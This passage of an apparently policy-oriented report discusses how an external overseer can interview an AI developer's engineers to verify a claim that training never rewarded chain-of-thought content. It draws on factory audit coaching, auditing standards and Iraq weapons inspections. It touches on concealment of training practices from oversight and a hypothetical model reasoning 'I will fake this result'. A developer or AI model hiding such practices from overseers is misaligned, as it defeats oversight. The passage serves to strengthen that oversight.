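A change of that kind need not harm the overseer much. In the previous section's example, a head of training who was hiding the fault would deny it 50% of the time, and a denial raised the probability of concealment from 20% to 71%. If knowing about SUE cut that rate to 40%, a denial would still raise the probability to 67%. The overseer would catch fewer lies but hear more admissions. These numbers are again invented, and a forthcoming liar may talk freely about everything except the fault.

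The mock suspects learned about the method, but not what evidence the interviewer had. A company that supplies its own records may know both. The experiments on early disclosure suggest that knowing the evidence does far more damage than knowing the method, so it is more important to keep the evidence confidential.

Larkfield could also rehearse its staff for weeks, with lawyers playing the overseer. The small effect in the experiment is probably a poor guide to what that would achieve.

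### Coaching in factories

Clothing and toy brands often buy from factories they don't own. To find out how those factories treat their workers, the brands rely on social audits, in which auditors inspect the site, read the records and interview workers. A factory that fails may lose its orders, so its managers have a strong reason to hide problems.

False information is common in these audits. According to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, researchers at Cornell University found that about 45% of 40,458 audits were unreliable. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more than half relied on falsified or unreliable information, which implies a share below 30% in the other countries. The unreliable audits made factories look better, with shorter working hours and much higher compliance with wage laws. The Toronto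 Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* gives a lower overall figure of 41%, from a book by the Cornell researcher Sarosh Kuruvilla.

These figures cover false records as well as coached workers, so they don't show how common coaching is. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors from 16 countries, 40% of whom had met workers who seemed to have been coached. The 40% includes auditors who had this impression only once, so it doesn't measure the share of workers who were coached, and the auditors may sometimes have been wrong.

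Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, has also collected accounts from workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Its investigators interview workers away from their workplaces and without their employers' knowledge. Young workers in India described memorising false dates of birth. A worker in Myanmar said managers handed out written answers to auditors' questions and hid the papers before the audit. Other workers in Myanmar said their factory paid workers two to six times the daily minimum wage for lying to auditors.

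Some workers had their own reasons to lie, because they feared that if the factory failed the audit, it would lose its orders and they would lose their jobs. Larkfield's managers could create the same fear by truthfully pointing out that a bad finding would delay the release and lower the value of everyone's shares. An overseer who looks only for explicit instructions to lie would miss this pressure.

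The factory's managers may not know about the coaching. The owner of two Malaysian factories asked for videotaped interviews with migrant workers to check that nobody in their home country had charged them for their jobs. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers whom Transparentem interviewed there said that recruitment agents had already charged them, then forced them to deny it on camera. One recalled an agent saying, "Whoever will not say this, his flight will be cancelled." The owner's check may have given the agents a reason to coach the workers. At Larkfield, a contractor that builds training environments might similarly pressure its staff into signing statements that no reward code received the reasoning. The overseer should question those staff directly, even if Larkfield collected the statements in good faith.

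Coached answers can also be supported by false records. At another factory in Malaysia, two workers said managers had asked many of them to sign a document stating, falsely, that the factory had already repaid their recruitment fees. About a year later, the day before an audit, managers told workers to say the same thing. The workers later received payments that they believed were the promised refunds, but an auditor who compared their answers with the document before then would have found that they matched. Statement-evidence consistency is therefore useful only if the records come from someone other than the coaches, or at least date from before the coaches had a reason to lie.

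Transparentem's evidence shows fairly convincingly that coaching happens and what forms it takes, but not how often. Investigators did not ask every worker about audits, and some workers said they had not seen the deception that colleagues described. Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Malaysia and Myanmar denied deceiving auditors. In one dispute, workers said they couldn't freely collect their passports from locked storage and that managers had told them to say otherwise. A local organisation hired by one of the factory's customers found no deception, but several workers then repeated the complaint to Transparentem.

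### Which auditors report more violations

Some audit teams find more than others at the same factory. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The researchers estimated how this number changed with the team and the circumstances, holding the factory and many other factors constant:

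| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
| --- | --- |
| The factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A member of the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all female, rather than all male | 0.35 more |
| The team included both men and women, rather than only men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
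| The factory had no warning of the visit | 0.2 more, possibly by chance |

Some teams may report more violations because they are stricter, not because they are more accurate. But the teams that reported more probably didn't visit worse factories, since the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who are mostly women, are more likely to talk openly to female auditors. Staff at Larkfield might likewise talk more openly to an interviewer who has worked as an engineer, though nobody has tested this.

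The result for unannounced visits is surprising, because Human Rights Watch warns that announcing an audit in advance increases the risk of coaching and false records. The estimated difference was in the expected direction, but one at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if advance notice had no effect. One possible explanation is that much of the deception doesn't depend on notice. A worker who memorised a false date of birth when the factory hired her can give it at any audit, announced or not. Larkfield's staff may likewise have spent months reading an internal page that repeats the system card's claim.

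Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, reports that a global clothing brand's own auditors recorded more violations than auditors from outside firms. Outside auditors did better when the brand also used its own auditors in the same market, or when it rotated the firms. Independent auditors are usually recommended because they have less reason to protect the factory, but they can still save money by doing less work if nobody supervises them closely. A regulator that hires a firm to question Larkfield's staff could therefore conduct some of the interviews itself and compare the results.

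Palmarozzo also found that remote audits of companies' management systems recorded fewer violations than in-person audits, possibly because remote auditors had more trouble getting information. The gap was smaller for teams that had visited the site more often before. Video calls would make it easier to interview Larkfield's staff on the same day, but the overseer might learn less from each person and could not easily tell who else was in the room.

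### Interviews outside the factory

People may give very different answers away from work. In *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct*, Egels-Zandén (2007) asked three Swedish toy retailers to name the Chinese factories that complied best with their labour rules. Two former factory workers, by then working with a Hong Kong campaign group, waited outside nine of these factories at mealtimes and interviewed 108 employees for about 20 minutes each, without warning the factories. All nine factories were breaking some of the nine rules that the study covered, and more than two-thirds were breaking most of them. Egels-Zandén concluded that the main explanation was probably that the factories had deceived the retailers' monitors.

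The retailers had picked these factories as their best, so bad luck in choosing factories probably doesn't explain the result. But about half of the people the interviewers approached refused to talk, and those with complaints may have been more willing. The interviewers also had political aims, which could have influenced the answers or the notes.

The study's method for counting violations limited the effect of honest mistakes. It counted a rule as broken only if at least two employees said so and nobody at the factory could provide evidence of compliance. Under the first condition alone, if each of 12 employees had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that a given rule was broken, two or more would do so about 12% of the time. Over nine rules, that would produce about one false violation per factory. The second condition makes such errors less likely, and in nearly all cases almost everyone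 at a factory gave similar answers. An overseer who questions many people about many details at Larkfield needs a similar safeguard.

*Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (Egels-Zandén, 2014) describes a return to four of the factories in 2009 with a similar method. By then the factories complied with nearly all the rules except those on working hours. Interviews outside the factory can therefore produce favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones, which answers part of the objection about the interviewers.

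Neither study compared the same workers' answers inside and outside the factory, so the effect of location remains uncertain. Interview time also matters. Transparentem describes two audits of one site with 1,500 to 2,000 workers. One company's team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problems needing immediate attention. A consultancy interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days, with individual interviews averaging 30 minutes, and found several such problems. The teams differed in more than speed, but a quick series of interviews is a poor basis for declaring a workplace free of problems.

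An overseer probably shouldn't question Larkfield's engineers outside the office at lunch, because they have confidentiality agreements and the questions are too technical to answer without looking at code. A rented meeting room nearby would provide much of the same privacy. A worker at one factory in Myanmar said that staff watched and listened while workers talked to auditors. A manager in the room at Larkfield could make engineers less candid, as government minders did when weapons inspectors questioned Iraqi scientists.

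### Signs of coaching

Suppose four of Larkfield's five engineers say, "The reward path was blind to reasoning by design." Someone could have coached them to say it, but the sentence could also come from an internal document they all read a year ago, or "reasoning-blind" could be Larkfield's usual name for this kind of software.

The overseer can often tell whether engineers were coached to repeat a sentence by searching for it in older documents. Suppose there is initially a 30% chance that Larkfield has coached the group. If coached engineers would all use the same sentence 60% of the time and uncoached engineers 20% of the time, hearing it from all of them raises the probability of coaching to 56%. If the sentence appears in no document written before the overseer announced the review, the chance that uncoached engineers would all use it might be only 2%. If the figure for coached engineers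 is still 60%, the probability of coaching rises to 93%.

Even proof that the engineers were coached would be weak evidence that the claim is false, because cautious lawyers may script the staff of a company that has nothing to hide. If 80% of companies with a false claim coach their staff, compared with 50% of those with a true one, proof of coaching raises the chance that Larkfield's claim is false only from 10% to 15%. More importantly, the overseer should then give the engineers' agreement much less weight.

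Agreement on trivial details may also be a sign of coaching. Honest people tend to forget small details, so it would be odd if all five engineers remembered without hesitation that a meeting began at 2 p.m. on 11 March. But they may have checked their calendars that morning, which is legitimate preparation. The overseer can ask each engineer how they know the time, and anyone who checked a calendar can show the entry.

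A coached person may also know little beyond the supplied answer. Transparentem suggests that auditors who doubt a young worker's age ask how long ago the worker left school, or how old the worker's brothers and sisters are. A worker who has memorised only a false date of birth must work out answers that fit it, and might say that an older sister is 17 after claiming to be 18. These are simple unanticipated questions, though Transparentem offers them as practical advice rather than as a tested method.

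Engineers at Larkfield might be coached to say that a shared component removes the reasoning before any reward code runs. The overseer could ask what happens to a training run when that component fails, and who repairs it. Someone who has worked on the component should know. But an honest engineer might know about it only from the documentation, so being unable to answer may show that their knowledge is second-hand, not that they were coached. The overseer should then find the person who maintains the component.

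People who should be interviewed may also be missing. At almost every site that Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers hid young employees during audits or told them to stay away. A Larkfield engineer who knows about the fault could be on holiday during the week of the interviews, for good reasons or bad. The overseer can compare the list of interviewees with the names in the reward code's history and ask to speak later to anyone who was absent.

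Nervousness is particularly weak evidence of coaching. One worker in Myanmar told Transparentem that she was afraid of giving auditors the wrong answer. An honest engineer may worry as much about getting a technical detail wrong in front of a regulator as a coached engineer might about departing from the script.

### What an overseer can do about coaching

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
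| Giving short notice | Short and colleagues found slightly more violations on unannounced visits, perhaps by chance | Staff have less time to get legal advice and check their records |
| Choosing the interviewees | No direct comparison, but a worker told Transparentem that managers had chosen whom auditors interviewed | The overseer needs a reliable list of who did what |
| Interviewing staff before they see the company's written answers | No direct comparison, but workers described learning written answers | The people who drafted the answers have already seen them |
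| Asking who prepared the interviewee | Workers have described coaching when they could speak privately | A few minutes, and perhaps an objection from the company's lawyers |
| Questioning former employees | Former managers helped Transparentem investigate false age certificates | Old or partial knowledge, confidentiality agreements and possible grudges |

Having the overseer choose the interviewees is probably the most valuable of these measures. Suppose 20 engineers worked on reward code and four of them saw the reasoning in its input. If Larkfield chooses five people for the overseer to question, it can leave out all four. If the overseer chooses five at random, it has a 72% chance of including at least one of the four. The overseer can do better by using the code's history to pick people who worked on the office-tasks environment in March. The company would lose some of its busiest engineers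 for an afternoon, but it would have to spare five people whoever chose them.

The overseer can easily ask each engineer whom they spoke to about the interview, what they read to prepare, and whether anyone suggested wording or discouraged them from mentioning something. A lawyer may object to questions about private legal advice, and the law on that varies, but the engineer can usually still say which technical documents they read and what their manager told them. The engineers may be less frank than the workers who told Transparentem's investigators about coaching, because those workers spoke without their employers' knowledge and everyone at Larkfield would know about a formal interview.

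The overseer can interview Larkfield's engineers before sending the company any assurance checklist (a list of assumptions that an evaluator asks a developer to confirm or deny in writing). The engineers then cannot have learned the official answers from the checklist. If the checklist goes out first, the overseer can ask Larkfield to show the completed version only to the people who drafted it, and question those people mainly about whom they consulted.

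Very short notice is harder to justify, because the benefit is uncertain and engineers who have not checked their records will make more honest mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to announce the general topic a week ahead but name the interviewees only on the morning of the interviews. Everyone who worked on reward code then has time to refresh their memory, and the company has to coach all 20 of them to be sure of coaching the five who will be interviewed.

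Former employees are useful because Larkfield can't require them to attend a briefing or threaten to dismiss them. At one Indian factory, Transparentem combined former managers' accounts with workers' identity documents and more than 150 medical certificates of age, and found signs that the factory had made young workers appear older. The company denied trying to mislead auditors. The documents mattered because a former manager may have a grudge, as may a former Larkfield employee. A former engineer who says that the reward code received the reasoning should also be able to say in which environment and roughly when, so that the overseer knows which records to request.

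Some people will want to say more after the interview. Transparentem recommends giving workers a direct way to contact the auditors later. An engineer who recited an approved phrase could then call the overseer and explain what it left out.

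## What financial auditors and weapons inspectors learned from interviews

Financial auditors routinely question a company's staff, but their rules don't let them rely on the answers alone. United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq used interviews to decide where to look, but relied on records and physical evidence to establish what had happened. In 1995 they exposed a biological weapons programme by comparing officials' stories with exporters' records. In 2003 Iraqi scientists truthfully denied having active weapons programmes, and the US government took their denials as a sign of coaching.

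### What audit standards require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2110*, auditors should ask top managers, the board's audit committee and internal auditors whether they know of any actual, alleged or suspected fraud. They should then ask other people who might know more or could confirm what managers said, such as junior staff, people who record unusual transactions, and in-house lawyers.

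The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets similar duties in its revised standard ISA 240, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. ISA 240 says that asking managers may reveal fraud by their employees but is "unlikely to provide useful information" about fraud by management. Larkfield's head of training might likewise give useful information about a contractor's mistake but little about who kept the word "never" in the system card.

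According to the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, questioning staff "does not provide sufficient audit evidence" by itself, and more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Likewise, in the earlier calculation, twenty interviews could not overcome a wrong account that everyone shared. The standard generally ranks independent sources above internal ones, evidence the auditor obtains directly above indirect evidence, and originals above copies. At Larkfield, a cloud provider's record of a training run would rank above the company's own summary of it, and a configuration file that the overseer opens would rank above a screenshot from a manager.

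When answers conflict, the IAASB requires that "the auditor shall investigate the inconsistencies". This applies whether managers disagree with each other or with their staff. The PCAOB similarly expects auditors to obtain evidence that addresses the conflict. Neither body treats a contradiction as proof of fraud.

Agreement between interviewees doesn't prove that they are honest either. The PCAOB's *AS 2401* warns that insiders who collude may give an auditor "consistent misleading explanations", and that even an auditor who has worked properly may believe them. If auditors find a fraudulent misstatement and suspect collusion, the IAASB requires them to reconsider evidence they have already accepted. Suppose two Larkfield engineers persuaded the overseer that the configuration file was only for a trial run, and the overseer later learned that a manager had given the engineers that explanation.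 The overseer would need to check the file again, along with anything else accepted on the engineers' word.

These standards give much more detail on whom to question than on how. They don't require auditors to question people separately, or to withhold evidence until someone has given an account. The IAASB suggests that senior auditors talk with interviewees to ask probing questions. It also requires some unpredictability in the choice of audit procedures, which makes preparation harder but doesn't make two people's answers independent.

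US law also restricts how companies may influence auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 13b2-2 in its current form under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits*, the SEC's notice of the rule, explains that officers, directors and people acting under their direction may not "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" an auditor of the company's financial statements. The rule applies if they knew or should have known that their actions, if successful, could make those statements materially misleading. A finance director who gave a clerk a false script could therefore break the rule without speaking to the auditor. But coaching an engineer about a system card would usually fall outside the rule, because a system card is not a financial statement.

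Auditors don't always do what the standards require. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by an SEC official, criticised auditors who had responded to fraud risks only by asking questions and had ignored contradictory information. An AI overseer could make the same mistakes even if it copied the audit rules exactly.

### How well auditors recognise deception

The best evidence on experienced auditors comes from a study of executives' public statements, *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017). Its participants were 31 current and retired auditors who averaged about 24 years' experience. Each judged four companies from their financial statements and about seven minutes of a conference call in which the chief executive answered investment analysts' questions. About half of the companies later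 corrected the results under discussion in circumstances that suggested fraud.

The researchers told some of the auditors that people who knowingly say something false often feel uncomfortable, and that signs of this discomfort can reveal deception. The others received only a general remark that some cues can help. The last two rows of the table assume that 10% of companies are fraudulent:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
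| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent companies judged correctly | 43% | 70% |
| Honest companies judged correctly | 83% | 72% |
| Chance of fraud after a verdict of "fraud" | 22% | 22% |
| Chance of fraud after a verdict of "no fraud" | 7.1% | 4.4% |

The instruction helped auditors catch more frauds, which made a verdict of "no fraud" more reassuring. A verdict of "fraud" was no stronger evidence than before, because the auditors also seemed to accuse honest companies more often, though that increase could have been due to chance.

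Even this benefit may be smaller in practice. Hobson and colleagues chose most of the recordings so that the fraudulent executives' voices showed more signs of discomfort than the honest executives' voices. An overseer can't choose interviewees that way, and research on demeanour gives little reason to expect such a clear difference. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, audit students who received the same instruction did no better than chance.

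The instructed auditors were also better at picking out the sentences that concerned the fraud. This may be the more useful result for an overseer, who can use a suspicious sentence to decide which record to request but can't do so from a general feeling that the speaker is lying.

Auditors seem to do worse in interviews. Hobson and colleagues summarise two experiments by Chih-Chen Lee and Robert Welker in which business students played audit clients. In the first, published in 2007, senior accountants were poor at detecting deception, and training did not help. In the second, published in 2008, experienced and inexperienced auditors paid attention to different cues, but neither group did better than chance. Other researchers hid signs of fraud in written case files, and fewer than half of the audit partners who read them found the fraud.

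Hobson and colleagues think incentives explain part of the problem. An auditor who raises a false alarm upsets the client and goes over budget. In one study, supervisors gave lower ratings to auditors who had acted on their suspicions. Over time, auditors may learn to explain warning signs away. An overseer whom Larkfield pays, or who needs Larkfield's permission to return next year, would face similar pressure. Factory auditors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them.

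#### Wording the questions

Auditors may learn more from an interview by changing the question than by watching the speaker. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to report misconduct if the auditor asked about "questionable behavior" instead of fraud. Telling them that others had similar suspicions also helped, but combining the two approaches did not help further, perhaps because the question then seemed less direct. The experiment measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would tell a real auditor.

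Financial Executives International's *How to Find The Fractional Truth* describes research which found that people are less likely to leave things out when asked directly. The two findings are compatible if the auditor asks directly about the facts and puts little emphasis on blame. At Larkfield, "Has the reasoning text ever turned up somewhere you didn't expect it?" would probably work better than either "Did anyone break the training policy?" or "Is there anything we should know?" The same research found that people who planned to deceive preferred email or video calls, which is another reason to hold important interviews in person.

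The Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices* recommends having two auditors at an interview, because deceptive staff may then talk more freely. In a technical interview, one person could ask the questions while another, who understands reward code, listens for gaps in the answers.

Overseers also need to check explanations for known faults. *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* (Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle, 2024) distinguishes excuses, which make an intentional act look accidental, from justifications, which make it look appropriate. If a Larkfield manager says a software bug exposed the reasoning, the overseer can look for the bug and its fix. If the manager says filtering transcripts doesn't count as punishing the reasoning, the overseer needs to ask what readers of the system card would have understood.

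None of these experiments tested the most important task here, interpreting conflicting answers from several insiders. Overseers have to look at real investigations for evidence on that.

### How inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological and chemical weapons, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq said it had no biological weapons, and when the first biological inspectors arrived that August, officials admitted only to a small military research project. Inspectors also visited Al Hakam, a remote plant that Iraq described as a civilian facility and later said made animal feed. It was Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin, but Iraq did not admit what it had made there for almost four years.

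The decisive evidence concerned growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Following leads from foreign intelligence, UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, mostly in 1988. Iraqi officials replied that the medium was for hospital diagnostic tests and that someone had ordered too much.

UNSCOM's April 1995 report to the Security Council explained why it was hard to believe that Iraq had imported 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium for its hospitals. The hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted almost two centuries. Much of the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, but hospital laboratories need small packages because it spoils soon after opening. Iraq could account for only about 22 tonnes. Officials said that the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals and that rioters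 had destroyed it after the war.

UNSCOM concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the missing material for weapons and used some of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced large quantities of anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied having put them into weapons.

On 8 August Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a farm holding more than half a million pages about its weapons programmes, and blamed Kamel for hiding them.

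| Source | What it contributed | Its main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews with officials | Specific explanations that inspectors could check, such as hospital use | Officials hid the programme for four years |
| Import and hospital records | Evidence of far more growth medium than civilian use could explain | They did not show whether Iraq had filled any weapons |
| Kamel's defection | It prompted Iraq to admit filling weapons and hand over documents | It came five weeks after Iraq had admitted producing the agents |

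Kamel's defection doesn't show that the inspections had failed, because Iraq had already been forced, over the growth medium, to admit that the programme existed. The world did learn about the bombs and warheads through the defection, and that part of the story reasonably fits US Vice President Dick Cheney's argument in August 2002 that defections had often revealed more than inspections.

The interviews mattered because inspectors could test each explanation. After officials said the medium was for hospitals, inspectors could check that claim against what hospitals used and how their laboratories bought the medium. If officials had said only that they didn't know, inspectors would have had less to disprove. But without the suppliers' information, inspectors wouldn't have known there were 39 tonnes to explain.

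An overseer could make the same kind of comparison at Larkfield. If engineers say the faulty setting affected only a small trial, the overseer can compare the cloud provider's bill with the computing such a trial would need. A bill for 200 times that amount would make their explanation very hard to believe, though it would not prove that the reward code received the reasoning.

Later that August, Kamel also told UN interviewers in Amman that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons on his orders. This answer received much less attention, and the interview notes became public only in 2003. An overseer who questions a former Larkfield employee should record the answers that favour the company as carefully as the accusations.

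### When true denials looked like coaching

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new body, UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix. Security Council Resolution 1441 gave them the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. The scientists they questioned said Iraq no longer had banned weapons programmes.

Few scientists would speak alone at first. Blix told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad, and that all had insisted on either having an Iraqi official present or meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. By 7 March inspectors had asked 38 people, and 10 had agreed to UNMOVIC's terms. Some wanted to record their interviews. Blix said it was difficult to rule out undue influence anywhere inside Iraq.

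He had also pointed out in January that an interviewee might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. Such a person could be honest and still want a witness or a tape. Similarly, a Larkfield engineer who asks to bring a lawyer may simply fear that a manager will later accuse them of leaking secrets.

On 5 February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam had warned scientists of serious consequences if they revealed sensitive information, and that intelligence agents had replaced experts at one site to deceive inspectors. If that was right, the scientists' denials were what one would expect from people hiding weapons. UNMOVIC was more cautious, and Blix warned against assuming that weapons existed just because Iraq could not account for them.

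After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than a thousand people, searched sites, read captured documents and questioned detained scientists and officials. In its main report, published in 2004, the group concluded that in 1991 Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons, and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996. The denials had been true on the central point, although some people had hidden old material. One nuclear scientist had kept documents and centrifuge parts buried in his garden since the early 1990s.

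#### What the denials were worth

The denials should have barely changed analysts' estimates. Suppose an analyst in 2003 was 80% sure that Iraq had active programmes. A scientist sitting beside a government official would almost certainly deny this whether or not it was true. If the chance of a denial was 98% with active programmes and 100% without them, the likelihood ratio was 0.98, and the analyst should have remained about 80% sure. The analyst could reasonably have ignored the denial, but had no reason to count it as evidence that the weapons existed.

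Iraq's earlier lies were a good reason to start with a high probability. But an analyst who used those lies to set the probability at 80%, and then used them again to interpret every denial as deceit, would have counted the same evidence twice. An overseer who has caught Larkfield in one false claim could easily make the same mistake when checking its next claim.

Iraqi scientists' private denials deserved more weight. In *State of War* (2006), the journalist James Risen describes how the CIA sent the scientists' relatives to question them before the 2003 war. About 30 relatives reported that the scientists had said the weapons programmes no longer existed. According to Risen, the CIA did not pass these reports on to the policymakers who needed them.

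Suppose that if the programmes had been active, each scientist would have had a 5% chance of admitting it to a relative. The chance of 30 denials would then have been 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If all 30 were certain to deny the programmes when they were inactive, their answers should have lowered the analyst's probability that the programmes were active from 80% to about 46%. This assumes the answers were independent and each scientist would have known of an active programme. A shared fear of the government would weaken the evidence, and a nuclear engineer might not have known about secret work on anthrax. Still, it seems unreasonable to give 30 private answers no weight.

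Attempts to comply with the UN's demands could look like concealment too. In one intercepted conversation, an Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and Powell cited this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, draws on captured documents and interviews with former officials. It concludes that the Iraqi government was trying to make sure it complied with UN resolutions. If a Larkfield manager tells staff to delete every mention of "reasoning reward" from a manual, the manager may be hiding a practice or removing a description of one that has ended. Comparing the old and new versions of the code would show which.

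#### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, without inspectors present and with poor records. Twelve years later its officials could truthfully say that the weapons were gone but could not fully prove it. They also gave inspectors new reasons for suspicion. Blix reported in January 2003 that Iraq's latest declaration left out about 650 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had in 1999 acknowledged importing. A resubmitted document was missing the table that listed the import, and someone had renumbered the pages.

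The Iraq Survey Group reported that members of Iraq's biological weapons programme had dumped deactivated anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991. They later concealed this from UN inspectors, apparently because they feared how he would react. Their false account of where the anthrax went made the true claim that it was gone less believable. Similarly, an engineer at Larkfield might have deleted a faulty version of the model but lie about how they did it, because their method broke a company rule.

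Interviews were more useful when they concerned something that had left physical traces, because traces can support an account better than another denial can. In February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Inspectors could question them separately about where they had worked, what they had destroyed and how. Iraq also dug up the remains of bombs designed to carry biological agents at a site where it said it had destroyed them. By 7 March Blix could report that the remains included eight complete bombs.

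Larkfield is also claiming that something didn't happen, so honest engineers could end up in the same position as the Iraqi scientists. If staff discarded the affected training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model, they should keep the settings, the earlier copy and a dated record of the decision. If they delete everything out of embarrassment, an overseer may later find the incident ticket but no proof of the restart. Larkfield does have an advantage over Iraq, because complete logs of what the reward code received could show that no reasoning ever reached it, while nobody kept a comparable record of every laboratory in Iraq.

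### Interviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The inspectors in Iraq had unusual powers because the Security Council had imposed inspections on a defeated country. Countries have voluntarily accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997. The treaty's verification annex gives inspectors "the right to interview any facility personnel in the presence of representatives" of the inspected country. Inspectors may also examine records they consider relevant to their mission.

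The country's representatives may object to a question they consider irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists it is relevant, the inspectors submit the question in writing and the country replies. The inspectors can also note in their report any refusal to allow an interview or an answer.

This procedure protects trade and military secrets, and lets a country correct misunderstandings immediately. Its drawback is that employees must answer in front of their government's representatives. Moving a disputed question into writing also gives the country time to agree on an answer, which it then gives in place of the employee. Inspectors could still use such an interview to find out which tank held a chemical or where the plant kept its delivery records, and then take a sample or read the records.

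An agreement with Larkfield could include a similar right to object without putting a company representative in every interview. An engineer could bring a lawyer who does not work for Larkfield, and either of them could pause the interview if a question touched on a trade secret. Before anyone consulted the company, the overseer would write down the question, the objection and what the engineer had already said.

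## Honest disagreement and sincere error inside a company

In 2003 Iraqi scientists told the truth, and analysts disbelieved them. An overseer could likewise reject a company's true claim because honest staff contradict each other about it. The overseer could also believe a false claim because honest staff agree on it. Further questions will usually clear up an honest contradiction, but sincere agreement on a falsehood is harder to catch because the overseer sees no reason in the answers to keep asking.

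### Why honest people contradict each other

With the figures used earlier, five honest people have a 23% chance of producing at least one contradiction about a true claim. That calculation treated their mistakes as random, but many honest contradictions have causes that an overseer can look for.

Divided knowledge is probably the most common cause of honest disagreement. If the overseer asks whether "the reward code" removes the reasoning, an engineer who built Larkfield's office tasks will answer about the code for those tasks, and one who built its mathematics problems will answer about the code for those problems. Both may say "we" without noticing that they are describing different software.

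Staff may also use one name for several versions of a model. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that Microsoft released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India without completing a required safety review. Mowshowitz himself describes this as a test of an early version of GPT-4. ChatGPT is a chatbot and GPT-4 is a model it can run on, so both descriptions could fit the same release. An overseer who asked two people whether "ChatGPT" had passed its review might get two different honest answers.

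Employees can also give conflicting accounts because a rule changed. If Larkfield let data filters read the reasoning until April and then banned the practice, an engineer who left in March and one who joined in May will describe opposite policies, and both will be right about the period they worked there.

Two figures can seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI disputes this. But the promise was for a fixed amount of computing power over four years, while the four people were apparently describing a share of the company's total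 capacity. If that capacity had tripled since the promise, a quarter of the promised amount would have been about 1.7% of the new total.

This reading may be too generous to OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, complained about the shortfall to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. She reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Still, an overseer should ask what a percentage refers to, and over what period, before deciding that anyone's figure is false.

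People also forget important things. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors, accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. When lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written the memo carefully, but he could not remember when a director had asked him for it, and was unsure whether one director or three had asked. If he could forget that in two years, an engineer can easily forget which of last year's training runs used a particular setting.

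### Two engineers and a length penalty

Suppose Larkfield's claim is true in the sense that matters most to evaluators, because no reward ever depended on the content of the model's reasoning. The overseer asks two engineers separately whether the company ever rewarded or punished the chain of thought. The office-tasks engineer says yes and the mathematics engineer says no.

The overseer asks each person how they know what they claim, when they saw it and which training run they mean. In February, the office-tasks engineer wrote a penalty that reduced the reward whenever the model's total output, including its reasoning, was too long. The code counted words without interpreting them. The penalty affected the second training run. The engineer thinks it punished the chain of thought, because the model learned to reason more briefly.

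The mathematics engineer knew about the penalty all along but did not consider it training on the chain of thought, because it treated "I will fake this result" the same as a line of algebra. The engineer also read the settings for the third run, which produced the released model, and saw that the penalty was off.

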